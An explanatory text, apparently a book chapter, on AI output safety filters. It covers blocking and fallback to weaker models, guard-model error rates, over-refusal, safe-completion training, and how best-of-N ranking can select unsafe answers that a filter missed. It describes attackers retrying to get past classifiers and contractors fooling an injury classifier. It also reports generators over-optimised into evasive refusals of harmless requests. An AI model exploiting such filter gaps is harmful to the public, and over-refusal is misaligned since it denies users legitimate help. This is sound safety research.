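In 2025, a classifier flag ended the answer, and Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* told developers to detect the refusal and reset the conversation. Now another model often answers instead. In Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answers requests that Fable 5 or 5.1 blocks as offensive hacking, and Opus 5 answers those blocked for biology. The user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. If users turn this feature off, the conversation pauses instead and they can edit their message. Developers using the API have to request the fallback themselves.

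If the classifier flags a streamed answer partway through, the fallback model receives the text so far and continues from there. If the server sends answers all at once, the fallback model starts from scratch. For about an hour afterward, the server sends later messages in the conversation straight to the fallback model instead of trying the blocked model first each time.

Falling back to a weaker model is like resampling once from a different generator. On the earlier attack prompt, one redraw from the same generator raised the harm rate from 9.5% to 17.6%. If the second draw instead came from a weaker model that gave a dangerous answer only 5% of the time, with an equally good filter, the rate would rise only to 9.9%. The fallback is safe only if the weaker model lacks the dangerous ability, so Anthropic sets the fallback rule for each model and subject, and some flagged requests get no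 fallback.

Attackers can still try again by resending the same request. To discourage large-scale attempts to get around the filter, Anthropic charges for some requests that it refuses before any output, including those in biology. It doesn't charge for early refusals in cybersecurity, where false alarms are more common. Attackers therefore pay for each retry in biology, but innocent users sometimes pay for requests that were refused by mistake.

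A block can also be hidden from users. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to degrade answers about developing advanced language models without telling users. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes the objections, including that users couldn't trust a model that secretly became less capable. Anthropic reversed the decision the next day. Simon Willison, who writes about language models, quotes its apology and its promise that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8.

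### One model under different safeguards

Classifiers now help decide who can use a model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (2026) describes them as configurations of the same model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic keeps this arrangement and invites organisations in those fields to apply for Mythos through verification programmes.

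Anthropic's head of product management for research told Fortune that greater confidence in the guardrails was a large part of the reason for releasing Fable 5 (*Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*, 2026). An attacker who gets past Fable's classifiers may therefore reach abilities that the company had previously offered only to selected partners. This makes a missed attack more harmful and a strict threshold easier to justify. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity and accepted that the classifiers would block some harmless work. The company reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, but it was assessing its own product.

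### Is blocking the norm?

Anthropic's published designs all block flagged answers. Any retry goes to a different model, and none of the designs ranks several candidates for safety. Blocking suits a public chatbot because it allows streaming and avoids the extra harm that resampling from the same model causes on attack prompts.

OpenAI uses a similar cascade, judging by Cunningham and colleagues' account of its 2025 system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. A fast classifier checks whether the content is about biology, and if it is, a second classifier that uses more compute examines it. Anthropic's first classifier looks for jailbreak attempts instead of a topic. The account doesn't cover what OpenAI does after a flag, or what Google does at any stage. Blocking is therefore the documented practice at one large developer, which is too little evidence to call it an industry norm. Companies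 could also resample or rerank for safety without disclosing it.

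## How much helpfulness does the filter cost?

A filter can only pass on answers that the generator can write, so how much it reduces helpfulness depends mainly on whether any of those answers is both safe and useful. If one is, the server can reject a harmful answer and send the good one, and the user loses only a little time. If every useful answer is also harmful, the user gets a refusal, an evasive answer or the fallback, however accurate the scorer is.

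Many prompts on sensitive subjects fall between these extremes. Suppose that 30% of the generator's answers to a prompt are harmful, 50% are safe and useful, and 20% are evasive. The scorer rejects every harmful answer and no evasive ones, but it also rejects 40% of the useful answers because they discuss the same dangerous subject. The table is calculated from these invented numbers.

| System | Safe and useful | Evasive answer or fallback | Harmful |
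|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Blocking | 30% | 70% | 0 |
| Unlimited resampling | 60% | 40% | 0 |
| Reranking 16 answers by harm score | 3% | 97% | about 0 |

Resampling gives more users a useful answer than the unfiltered generator does, because some redraws replace harmful answers with useful ones. Reranking almost eliminates useful answers if evasive answers always have the lowest harm scores, because the server then sends an evasive answer whenever the 16 candidates include one. When 20% of the generator's answers are evasive, this happens with probability $1 - 0.8^{16}$, or 97%. Even if only 1% were evasive, the reranker would send an evasive answer to 15% of users.

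### A case where strict filtering cost almost nothing

The most favourable result comes from an early experiment at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) gave a language model three sentences from a piece of fan fiction and had it write a fourth. The new sentence was not allowed to introduce an injury (including illness or death) to any character. They chose injury as a stand-in for catastrophic failure because people without special training can recognise it.

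The generator had 2.7 billion parameters and the classifier 304 million. The system used resampling, drawing up to 100 sentences until one passed. To set the threshold, the researchers asked raters to compare filtered and unfiltered sentences. If raters preferred the filtered sentences 50% of the time, filtering had not reduced quality. The researchers chose the strictest threshold at which the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for this rate stayed above 48%. For the final classifier, this threshold was 0.18%, so the filter rejected sentences with even a very low score for injury.

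At that threshold, the classifier rejected 24.5% of harmless sentences. In a test on 5,000 prompts, raters still preferred the filtered output 49.4% of the time, with a margin of 0.67 percentage points. Ties counted as half a win, and a prompt counted as a loss if the filter rejected all 100 sentences.

The classifier missed 2 of the 2,447 injurious sentences in a test set of about 100,000. With so few misses, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%. Ziegler and colleagues estimate that the filtered system would introduce an injury in about 2 of every 100,000 sentences, compared with about 2,400 without the filter. Their upper estimate is 5.6 in 100,000, and they warn that even this may be too low.

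Rejecting a quarter of the harmless sentences reduced helpfulness so little because the server could sample another sentence, and a story can continue in many ways. Blocking with the same classifier, without resampling, would have left about 26% of prompts without a continuation. If each of those had counted as a loss and the rest as ties on average, the preference rate would have been about 37%.

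Instead, the system used more computation. During resampling, the filter rejected 50% to 60% of the sentences, which implies an average of 2 to 2.5 draws per prompt. If the rejections had been spread evenly over prompts, 1.4 draws per prompt would have been enough. As in the earlier formulas, most of the extra draws went to the difficult prompts.

For some prompts, none of the 100 sentences passed. One such prompt describes the smell of blood filling the air and creatures with glowing eyes turning on a group of soldiers. A harmless next sentence must exist, but the generator didn't write one that this classifier would accept. Such cases barely change an average preference rate. A filter that fails completely on 1% of prompts and makes no difference on the rest lowers the rate only from 50% to 49.5%, and the lower end of Redwood's interval is compatible with complete failure on about 2.5%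 of prompts.

### Adversarial training did not produce the low miss rate

Ziegler and colleagues also trained the classifier on examples designed to fool it. Contractors first wrote injurious passages that the classifier accepted. GPT-3 then paraphrased these, and in a third round contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. The three rounds of training raised the average time contractors needed to find a new failure from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

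On ordinary sentences, however, the original classifier also missed 2 of 2,447, and raters preferred its filtered output 49.3% of the time. The low miss rate on ordinary text therefore came from the strict threshold. Adversarial training made failures harder to find, but contractors could still find one within half an hour. Many of the failures they found were borderline, such as a passage implying that a character's father had died earlier. But after trying for about an hour, one of the researchers got the final classifier to accept a sentence in which a character's heart explodes.

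The researchers caution that strict thresholds may reduce helpfulness more on other open-ended tasks. This is likely because some requests have few acceptable answers. A reader who wants the next sentence of a story will accept almost any competent one, but a user who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix needs specific names. If the classifier rejects every answer that includes those names, resampling won't produce a satisfactory one.

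### Why selecting for harmlessness favours evasive answers

Reinforcement learning can produce the same evasiveness that Ganguli and colleagues saw in their reranking system. Early in their project, Bai and colleagues found that many of their trained generators gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy or other professional help to users who expressed any displeasure.

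Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. During training, they tracked both scores on held-out prompts. The generator's harmlessness scores rose to the top of the range found in the human comparison data, while its helpfulness scores stayed well within the normal range. Such a generator would be very hard to attack but not very useful.

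One cause is that harmlessness is easier to learn than helpfulness. The generator can get a good score on a harmful request just by recognising it and writing something like "I can't answer that". A helpful answer requires knowledge and skill that vary from one question to the next.

The other cause was that crowdworkers continued each conversation from the more harmful reply, as in the experiment by Ganguli and colleagues, so the conversations got steadily worse. After the first turn, the data rarely included a good reply to a harmful request, so the generator learned what to avoid but not what to say instead.

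Bai and colleagues wanted the assistant to explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it, a skill they called "hostage negotiation". They partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. They also planned to have workers choose the best reply instead of the worst. In early trials, some workers were confused by having to pick the least harmful reply while trying to provoke harm, which led to errors in the data.

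Bai and colleagues found that a preference model trained mainly on harmlessness did much worse than chance at predicting which answer people found more helpful. Such a model tends to score the less helpful answer higher, so a reranker that uses it will select against helpful answers. Larger preference models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons predicted both better.

A harm classifier with a threshold favors refusals less. In the first section's example about cleaning products, useful answers passed the threshold of 0.5 along with the refusal. A stricter threshold favors refusals more, and at 0.1 only the refusal would have passed.

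Training can also reduce helpfulness more than reranking does. A reranker can return an evasive answer only if the generator writes one, but training can make nearly every answer evasive. Filtering can't then bring back the useful answers.

### False alarms in recent guard models

Recent tests of guard models usually use the false-alarm rate to measure how much filtering reduces helpfulness. This rate depends heavily on the texts in the test, and it means little without the miss rate at the same threshold.

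In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guard models on prompts, reasoning and final answers from four open generators. Two of the generators had been deliberately edited to remove their refusals, so 45% of the final answers were harmful. Three large language models voted on the correct labels. Google's ShieldGemma models and Llama Guard 2 rejected harmless text far more often than they missed harmful text, while WildGuard and Llama Guard 4, among others, had the opposite problem. YuFeng-XGuard-8B balanced the two errors best on final answers.

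*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) used 1,445 prompts, including 12 kinds of attack. The next table combines both papers' results, with the second paper's accuracy figures converted to error rates.

| Guard model | Text checked | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | Final answers in *TRACE* | 14.8% | 10.6% |
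| PolyGuard-8B | Prompts in *TRACE* | 9.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Prompts in the 2025 test | 8.8% | 18.0% |
| WildGuard-7B | Prompts in the 2025 test | 8.2% | 22.0% |
| Llama Guard models | Prompts in the 2025 test | 1% to 3% | 78% to 96% |

The Llama Guard models raise the fewest false alarms, but *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* shows that they let through most of the harmful prompts. The best-balanced model in *TRACE* would reject about one harmless answer in seven. That rate would be intolerable in a public product, but ordinary answers are probably easier to judge than those in *TRACE*, which include safe replies to harmful and disguised requests.

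Two other benchmarks specifically test for over-refusal. XSTest contains harmless prompts with words that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that Arbiter, a guard model that reasons before giving a verdict, has a false-alarm rate of 4.8% on XSTest. OR-Bench is larger and has a similar purpose. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard rejected 22 of 1,000 OR-Bench prompts and 11 of 805 everyday instructions from AlpacaEval.

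The choice of test prompts can change the measured share of harmless prompts blocked by a factor of six or more. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested two guards on 100 harmless prompts that OR-Bench's designers had selected for difficulty and 100 that the researchers treat as ordinary. Their figures imply that WildGuard blocked 78% of the difficult prompts and 13% of the ordinary ones. Llama Guard 3 blocked 10% and 1%, but it blocked only 81% of plainly harmful prompts, while WildGuard blocked all of them.

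Most of these tests check the prompt before the generator has answered. Checking the answer should cause fewer false alarms, because a harmless answer can show that a suspicious question was innocent. *SelfGrader* (2026) tested Llama Guard with Vicuna-13B, an older open model, as the generator. The false-alarm rate was 5.4% when Llama Guard checked only the prompt and 1.0% when it checked after generation. *Safe responses matter* (2026) applies the same idea to models that accept images. In its training data, an example is labeled unsafe only when a harmful request succeeds, not when the model handles the request safely.

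### From benchmarks to real traffic

Benchmarks like XSTest consist of the harmless prompts most likely to cause false alarms, so their results are a poor guide to how often ordinary users will encounter one. The final CBRN system described in the previous section refused only 0.05% of production traffic. That rate is low partly because the system covers a narrow subject, and few conversations involve anything close to weapons.

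A filter that wrongly blocks few conversations overall can still block a large share of those from a small group. If one conversation in 1,000 comes from someone with a legitimate question about dangerous chemistry, and the filter blocks half of these, it wrongly blocks only 0.05% of all traffic, and most users never notice. A developer therefore needs to measure the rate of wrongful blocking both across all traffic and among people who work on the restricted subjects.

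Operators can preserve more helpfulness by filtering strictly only where the harm would be severe. *PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, describes a guard that reads the generator's internal states and allows a separate threshold for each category of harm. Its designers also calibrate thresholds separately for prompts and answers. An operator could then accept many false alarms about weapons without also blocking mild profanity.

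An evaluator also needs to know whether the filter or the generator refused. Zhang and colleagues point out that a block replaces the answer with a fixed text, so an evaluator can count blocks by exact match and attribute the remaining refusals to the generator. In their tests with disguised harmful prompts, WildGuard accounted for only 41% to 45% of the whole system's refusals. The same count works for harmless prompts, but it can overstate how much helpfulness is lost to the filter, because the generator would have refused some of the blocked prompts anyway. To find how many refusals the filter adds, the evaluator has to run the same prompts without it and compare.

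### Does a refusal count as zero?

Evaluators also disagree about how to score an answer that helps only in part. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) counts a safe partial answer to a harmless question as a success on FalseReject, another over-refusal benchmark, but counts a partial refusal as a failure in its error rate for XSTest. If a system answers 80 of 100 harmless questions fully and 15 partly, and refuses 5, its success rate is 95% by the first measure, and its error rate could be 20% by the second.

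The same XSTest formula combines over-refusal and compliance with unsafe prompts into one error rate, weighted by the test's 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. A system that refuses 20% of safe prompts and complies with 2% of unsafe ones has a combined error rate of 12%, and so does a system that refuses 2% of safe prompts and complies with 24.5% of unsafe ones, although most developers would consider the two very different. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) avoids this by measuring over-refusal on only the 250 safe prompts, and it reports the two kinds of error separately on its own tests. However, it uses WildGuard to recognise refusals and counts any verdict its software can't read as a non-refusal, which may make over-refusal look slightly rarer than it is.

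Redwood's preference test gave a missing sentence the worst possible score. The researchers got broadly similar results when they scored a row of dots as the fallback instead, which makes sense if few prompts ended in the fallback. The choice of fallback matters much more for blocking, where every rejection leads to it. If a bare refusal is worth nothing and an explanation with a safer suggestion is worth half as much as a full answer, sending 10% of users the explanation instead of the refusal halves the loss of helpfulness.

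### Training the generator to write safer useful answers

A developer can also reduce the conflict by changing what the generator writes. OpenAI did this for GPT-5 with safe-completion training. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They argue that ordinary refusal training teaches a model to judge the user's intent, although a student and an attacker can send the same request. Their example is a question about the electrical circuit needed to ignite a pyrotechnic material from a distance. OpenAI's earlier o3 model gave full specifications when the wording resembled an engineering exercise and refused outright when the wording was more suspicious, even though both versions asked for the same information.

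Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. In a first stage, the model learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous details, and a refusal with a reason and alternatives. Reinforcement learning then gives each answer a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1, and uses their product as the reward:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

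A dangerous answer with $s = 0$ gets no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but gets little reward because its helpfulness score $h$ is low. Explaining the refusal and suggesting a safe alternative raises $h$, so the generator can learn to respond better to requests it can't fulfil. The data of Bai and colleagues lacked this signal about what a good reply to a harmful request looks like.

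With the product as the reward, though, a very useful answer that slightly violates the policy can still score higher than a safe but less useful one. An answer with $h = 1$ and $s = 0.6$ gets a reward of 0.6, while a safe alternative with $h = 0.5$ and $s = 1$ gets 0.5. A filter would reject the first answer if its safety score were below the threshold, however helpful it was.

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways besides safety training. An automatic grader marked each answer to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users as safe or unsafe, and rated the safe answers from 1 to 4 for helpfulness. In the controlled comparison, the version with safe-completion training was safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent was unclear,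 and about as safe on benign and malicious prompts. Its safe answers scored slightly higher for helpfulness on benign and dual-use prompts, and more than a point higher on malicious ones.

The large gain on malicious prompts is partly due to the scoring scale, which rewards the same behaviour as the training. A bare refusal gets the lowest score, safety advice gets a 2 and a concrete alternative gets a 3. A person with harmful intent may not value the alternative at all. Only safe answers are scored, so the two models' averages also cover somewhat different sets of answers.

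Human reviewers provide a better check because they didn't see OpenAI's policy or know which model wrote each answer. They compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

| Model | Answers judged safe | Judged more helpful than the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair: safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

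The other helpfulness comparisons were ties. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training also cut by a third the share of answers rated clearly unsafe. The remaining unsafe answers tended to be less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Differences between the two models other than safety training may explain some of this gap.

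All of this evidence comes from OpenAI, but the controlled comparison and the blind reviewers make it fairly convincing. Later work continues in the same direction. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, doesn't change which requests a model refuses, but steers the refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

Safe-completion training doesn't remove the need for a filter, since reviewers still judged one answer in ten unsafe on these difficult prompts. But it can reduce the helpfulness lost to filtering by providing better answers to choose from. Suppose training changes the mix in this section's first example to 5% harmful, 90% safe and useful, and 5% evasive, while the scorer's error rates stay the same. Resampling would then send a useful answer 92% of the time instead of 60%, and blocking would send one 54% of the time instead of 30%. Reranking 16 candidates by harm score alone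 would still send an evasive answer 56% of the time.

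## What happens when a helpfulness score picks among the answers that pass?

Reranking by harm score alone tends to select evasive answers, so getting useful ones requires a second score for helpfulness and a rule that combines the two. Some rules let high helpfulness offset harm, and others don't. With many candidates, the helpfulness score can also favour the few harmful answers that the safety check missed.

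### Four rules for combining two scores

The simplest rule is a weighted sum. If $r$ is an answer's helpfulness score and $s$ is the estimated probability that it is safe, the server sends the answer with the highest value of $r + ws$, where the weight $w$ sets how much safety counts. The result also depends on the scales of the two scores. If helpfulness runs from −5 to 5 and the probability from 0 to 1, a sum with $w = 1$ will mostly follow helpfulness. When Glaese and colleagues trained Sparrow by reinforcement learning, they put the scores on a common scale before adding them, by subtracting a running mean from each and dividing by a running standard deviation.

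To rerank Sparrow's finished answers, they used a product instead:

$$R = \frac{e^{r}}{e^{r} + e^{\bar r}}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} s_i\right)^{1/n}$$

Here $r$ is the answer's score from the preference model, $\bar r$ is the average score on a validation set, and $s_i$ is the estimated probability that the answer follows rule $i$. The first factor has the Bradley-Terry form, so it estimates how often people would prefer this answer to one with an average score. It can't exceed 1, and raising the answer's score from 2 points above average to 4 increases it only from 0.88 to 0.98, so extra helpfulness soon stops making up for a low rule score.

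The second factor is the geometric mean of the rule scores. It is zero if any rule score is zero, but when there are many rules, one very low score reduces it only modestly. Suppose the formula covers all 23 of Sparrow's rules and an answer almost certainly breaks one, with a score of 0.01, and follows the others perfectly. The geometric mean is still 0.82. To halve the result, a single rule's score would have to fall to about one in 8 million. The ordinary average, which Glaese and colleagues used in training, is even higher, at 0.96. Multiplying the rule scores without taking the root would give 0.01, but it would also give low results to harmless answers whose scores are all slightly below 1. An answer with a score of 0.95 on every rule would end up with 0.31.

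A third rule discards every answer below a safety threshold and sends the most helpful of the rest, much as LaMDA did with its quality score. If no answer passes, the system sends a fallback. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies this rule under the name constrained best-of-N.

The fourth rule subtracts a penalty for harm. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, pick the answer with the highest value of

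$$r - \lambda c$$

where $c$ is the harm cost from a separate model and $\lambda$ is the price of harm. For a single choice among finished answers this is just another weighted sum. What is new is that the method calculates the weight from a limit on average harm, so the designer doesn't have to guess it.

### The same four answers under each rule

Suppose again that a user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, and the generator writes four answers. Answer A gives amounts and a way to trap the gas in a room, B explains the dangerous pairs with a lot of chemical detail, C lists the pairs with advice on ventilation, and D only advises against mixing cleaners. The scores are invented. Helpfulness is measured relative to the average answer, so $\bar r = 0$. There is a single safety rule, the safety score threshold is 0.9, the cost is $1 - s$, and $\lambda$ is 10. The highest value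 in each of the last four columns is in bold.

| Answer | Helpfulness $r$ | Safety $s$ | Sum $r + s$ | Product | Threshold, then $r$ | $r - 10(1 - s)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.30 | **3.30** | 0.29 | Rejected | −4.0 |
| B | 2.0 | 0.80 | 2.80 | **0.70** | Rejected | 0.0 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.92 | 1.92 | 0.67 | **1.0** | 0.2 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.49 | 0.62 | 0.5 | **0.4** |

Each rule selects a different answer. Ranking by the sum selects the dangerous one because the helpfulness scores are more spread out than the safety scores. If the designer first normalised both scores over these four answers, ranking by the sum would select B.

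The product also depends on how many rules the system checks. If it checked 22 more rules and all four answers followed them perfectly, the geometric mean would raise A's safety factor from 0.30 to 0.95. A would then have the highest product, although the answers had not changed. A designer who adds rules to make this kind of system stricter may therefore weaken the effect of each rule.

No weighted sum would choose C, because C beats D only if $\lambda$ is below about 7.1 and beats B only if $\lambda$ is above about 8.3. Smaller values of $\lambda$ select A or B, and larger values select D. A designer who considers 0.9 safe enough and wants the most helpful answer above that level therefore needs a threshold. But a threshold ignores differences in safety among the answers that pass, so it would select an answer with a safety score of 0.90 over one with 0.99 if the first were slightly more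 helpful.

### Calculating the price of harm

Chittepu and colleagues start from the problem of training a generator to maximize average helpfulness, minus a penalty for moving away from the original generator, while keeping its average harm score within a limit $\tau$. For any given weight $\lambda$ on harm, the ideal generator has the form described earlier for reinforcement learning, with $r - \lambda c$ in place of the score. Raising $\lambda$ never raises this generator's average harm score, so a program can find the right value by raising $\lambda$ when the average is above the limit and lowering it when the average is below. The program can reweight the same answers for each $\lambda$ instead of generating new ones. Chittepu and colleagues used 20 answers to each of 2,000 prompts. They repeated the calculation on 10,000 random resamples, which took about two minutes, and chose a value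 near the top of the resulting range in case real prompts turned out to be more difficult.

The next table shows how the trade-off changed with the limit when Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, generated 20 candidates per prompt. Lower cost scores mean less harm.

| Limit on average cost | Price $\lambda$ | Average cost reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
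| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | No solution | – |

Picking the most helpful answer already met a harm limit of −3. Tightening the limit from −4.25 to −4.50 reduced harm only slightly but required a penalty on harm ten times as large, because the generator's other answers were little safer than those already picked. At −5, no penalty was large enough to meet the limit.

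The theory describes an ideal generator that best-of-N only approximates, so the penalty also depends on how many candidates the server draws. Chittepu and colleagues advise against drawing fewer candidates than in the calibration, because the calculated penalty would then be too high.

The limit also applies only to the average. If 95 of every 100 answers have a cost of −5 and the other five have a cost of +15, the average is −4, so a system with a limit of −4 would pass despite five very harmful answers. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that limits on expected cost can miss rare but severe failures. A cost of −4 also doesn't correspond to a known amount of harm, because the cost model learned from comparisons. The researchers used a limit of −4 for Llama and 0.8 for a Qwen model, depending on the costs the two generators already had.

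The test used 1,024 prompts and separate models to score helpfulness and harm. Best-of-20 with the calculated harm penalty balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than the other methods that leave the generator unchanged. Methods that steered each token produced less helpful answers than the unsteered generator. Safe RLHF, which trains the generator under the same kind of constraint, did better than all of them.

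GPT-4o-mini, used as a second judge, gave about the same ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness whether the penalty $\lambda$ was 0, 0.6 or 2. Chittepu and colleagues argue that this judge confuses the two qualities, since its ratings for them had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. That is plausible, but the ratings would also stay about the same if the penalty had mostly changed features of the answers that only reward models of this type respond to. The paper has no human ratings, which could settle the question.

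### How ranking can undo a filter

With a threshold, an answer that fails the filter is rejected however helpful it is. This only partly protects against the problems of the other rules, because the filter sometimes passes unsafe answers, and the helpfulness score can then select one of them. Wachi and colleagues call it "safety hacking" when the selected answer passes the learned safety check but is in fact unsafe.

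The worst case takes one line to derive. Suppose that each draw has a 1% chance of producing an answer that is unsafe, passes the filter, and has a higher helpfulness score than any safe answer the generator could write. If even one such answer is among the candidates, no safe answer can win. The chance of sending an unsafe answer is therefore at least

$$1 - 0.99^N$$

This is 1% for a single draw, 15% for 16 draws, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. These are lower bounds because other unsafe answers might win too. Resampling from the same generator with the same filter could never raise the harm rate above the unsafe share of the answers that pass, which is about 1% if nearly all answers pass, but ranking can.

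The general case allows safe answers to score highly as well. Pick any helpfulness score $t$. Let $a$ be the probability that a draw is safe, passes and scores above $t$, and let $b$ be the same probability for an unsafe draw. The system certainly sends an unsafe answer if no safe candidate scores above $t$ and at least one unsafe candidate does, which happens with probability

$$(1-a)^N - (1-a-b)^N$$

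With $a$ at 0.1%, $b$ at 1% and 100 draws, this is 57%. The result depends on which group is more common among the very highest scores. If unsafe answers increasingly dominate there, the chance of sending one approaches 100% as $N$ grows, even if the filter misses very few.

A safety scorer that is accurate on average can still let the system send unsafe answers. Wachi and colleagues construct a case with two possible answers, where the unsafe one appears with probability $\varepsilon$, just passes the filter, and has a slightly higher helpfulness score. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1% and the threshold is 0.8, the safety scorer's root-mean-square error is only 0.025. But with about 3,000 draws, the system sends the unsafe answer 95% of the time.

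A simulation in the paper shows that drawing many answers doesn't by itself make unsafe selections more common. In it, 39% of answers were safe and passed, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter rejected the rest. The safe answers were truly better, but the helpfulness scores of the unsafe ones had five times as much random error. With one draw, 2.3% of the answers sent were unsafe, and with 8,192 draws nearly all were. When both groups had the same amount of error, ranking improved safety because the better answers reliably scored highest, and unsafe selections fell to zero by 32 draws.

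### Two reward models, two opposite results

Wachi and colleagues then tested real models on 714 adversarial prompts from JailbreakBench, HarmBench and AdvBench, three collections of harmful requests. Qwen2.5 7B, an open model from 2024, wrote 256 answers to each prompt. Llama Guard 3 removed every answer whose estimated probability of being safe was below 95%. A reward model called Beaver picked the most helpful of the remaining answers. The HarmBench classifier, which played no part in the selection, checked whether the chosen answer was unsafe.

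With Beaver, the share of unsafe selections rose from 9.1% with one draw to 13.4% with 256. The researchers then replaced Beaver with a newer reward model, Skywork, and left the candidates, the filter and the judge unchanged. With 256 draws, the share fell to 6.8%.

The helpfulness score can select an unsafe answer either because every answer that passed is unsafe, or because at least one safe answer passed but an unsafe one scored higher. The next table shows the two cases separately. Its rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

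| How the unsafe answer won | One draw | 256 draws, Beaver | 256 draws, Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safe answer passed | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| It outscored every safe answer that passed | 0 | 11.7% | 5.3% |
| Total | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |

Drawing more answers almost always produced at least one safe answer that passed, but with Beaver choosing, the system often sent an unsafe one even when a safe one was available. Part of the reason may be that Beaver comes from Safe RLHF, which scores helpfulness and harm separately, and a pure helpfulness score is likely to favour an answer that complies with a harmful request. Wachi and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but among the answers that passed, Beaver gave very high scores to a larger share of the unsafe ones than of the safe ones, while Skywork gave them to a larger share of the safe ones.

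These percentages leave out prompts for which no answer passed, which affects the comparison between small and large $N$. For a second filter, ShieldGemma, combined with Beaver, the paper reports that unsafe selections rose from 12.1% to 14.8% of answered prompts as $N$ increased, while the share of prompts with no passing answer fell from 14% to 1%. As a share of all prompts, unsafe answers therefore rose from about 10.4% to 14.6%. The extra draws helped the system answer more prompts, but some of those additional answers were harmful.

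The experiment is good evidence that the choice of reward model matters, because the unsafe share differed by a factor of two between the two runs with 256 draws, and only the reward model changed. It is weaker evidence about how much real harm ranking adds. The HarmBench classifier makes mistakes too, and if it tends to label detailed but harmless answers unsafe, a score that favours detail will appear to cause harm. A separate check partly addresses this concern. GPT-5 mini rated Beaver's selections worse as $N$ grew, although its scale also gave zero to safe but useless answers.

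Even with Beaver and 256 draws, the rate of unsafe selections was far below the 92% that the 1% example gives for 256 draws, so the results also don't show that unsafe selections become nearly certain in practice. Skywork's good result covers only up to 256 draws from one small generator, and a few unsafe answers with extreme scores could still reverse it at larger $N$. All the prompts were harmful requests, so none of these rates applies to ordinary traffic.

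### Limiting how far selection can concentrate

If the trouble comes from always sending the top-scoring answer, one remedy is to choose less decisively. Wachi and colleagues propose constrained pessimistic sampling, or cPes, which picks at random among the answers that pass, with better odds for higher scores. It first limits the scores to a fixed range, so that no extreme score can dominate. Then it gives answer $i$ the weight

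$$w_i = \max\left(0, \frac{r_i - m}{\beta}\right)$$

and chooses $m$ so that the average weight is 1. The setting $\beta$ controls caution. Suppose four answers pass with scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Best-of-4 always sends the last one. With $\beta = 1$, cPes sends the four answers 0%, 8%, 33% and 58% of the time, and with $\beta = 4$ the odds are 16%, 22%, 28% and 34%.

If the allowed scores cover a range of width $D$, no weight can exceed $1 + D/\beta$. When this maximum is 4, selection can make an answer at most four times as likely as a random choice among the passing answers would. If 1% of passing answers are unsafe, the system sends one at most 4% of the time, whether it draws 10 candidates or 10,000. Best-of-N can make an answer up to $N$ times as likely, so its maximum grows with the number of candidates.

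The paper proves a more general bound for any method of choosing among the passing answers. If $\kappa$ is the unsafe share of those answers and $C$ is the average squared weight, the share of unsafe answers sent differs from $\kappa$ by at most

$$\sqrt{(C-1)\,\kappa\,(1-\kappa)}$$

A purely random choice has $C = 1$, so the bound is zero and the unsafe share is exactly $\kappa$. The remedy still lets some unsafe answers through, because the filter missed them and cPes has no further information about which they are. If 9% of the passing answers are unsafe, even the most cautious setting sends an unsafe answer 9% of the time. A less cautious setting can still favour unsafe answers. In the example with four scores, an unsafe answer with the top score would be chosen 58% of the time with $\beta = 1$, compared with 25% under a random choice.

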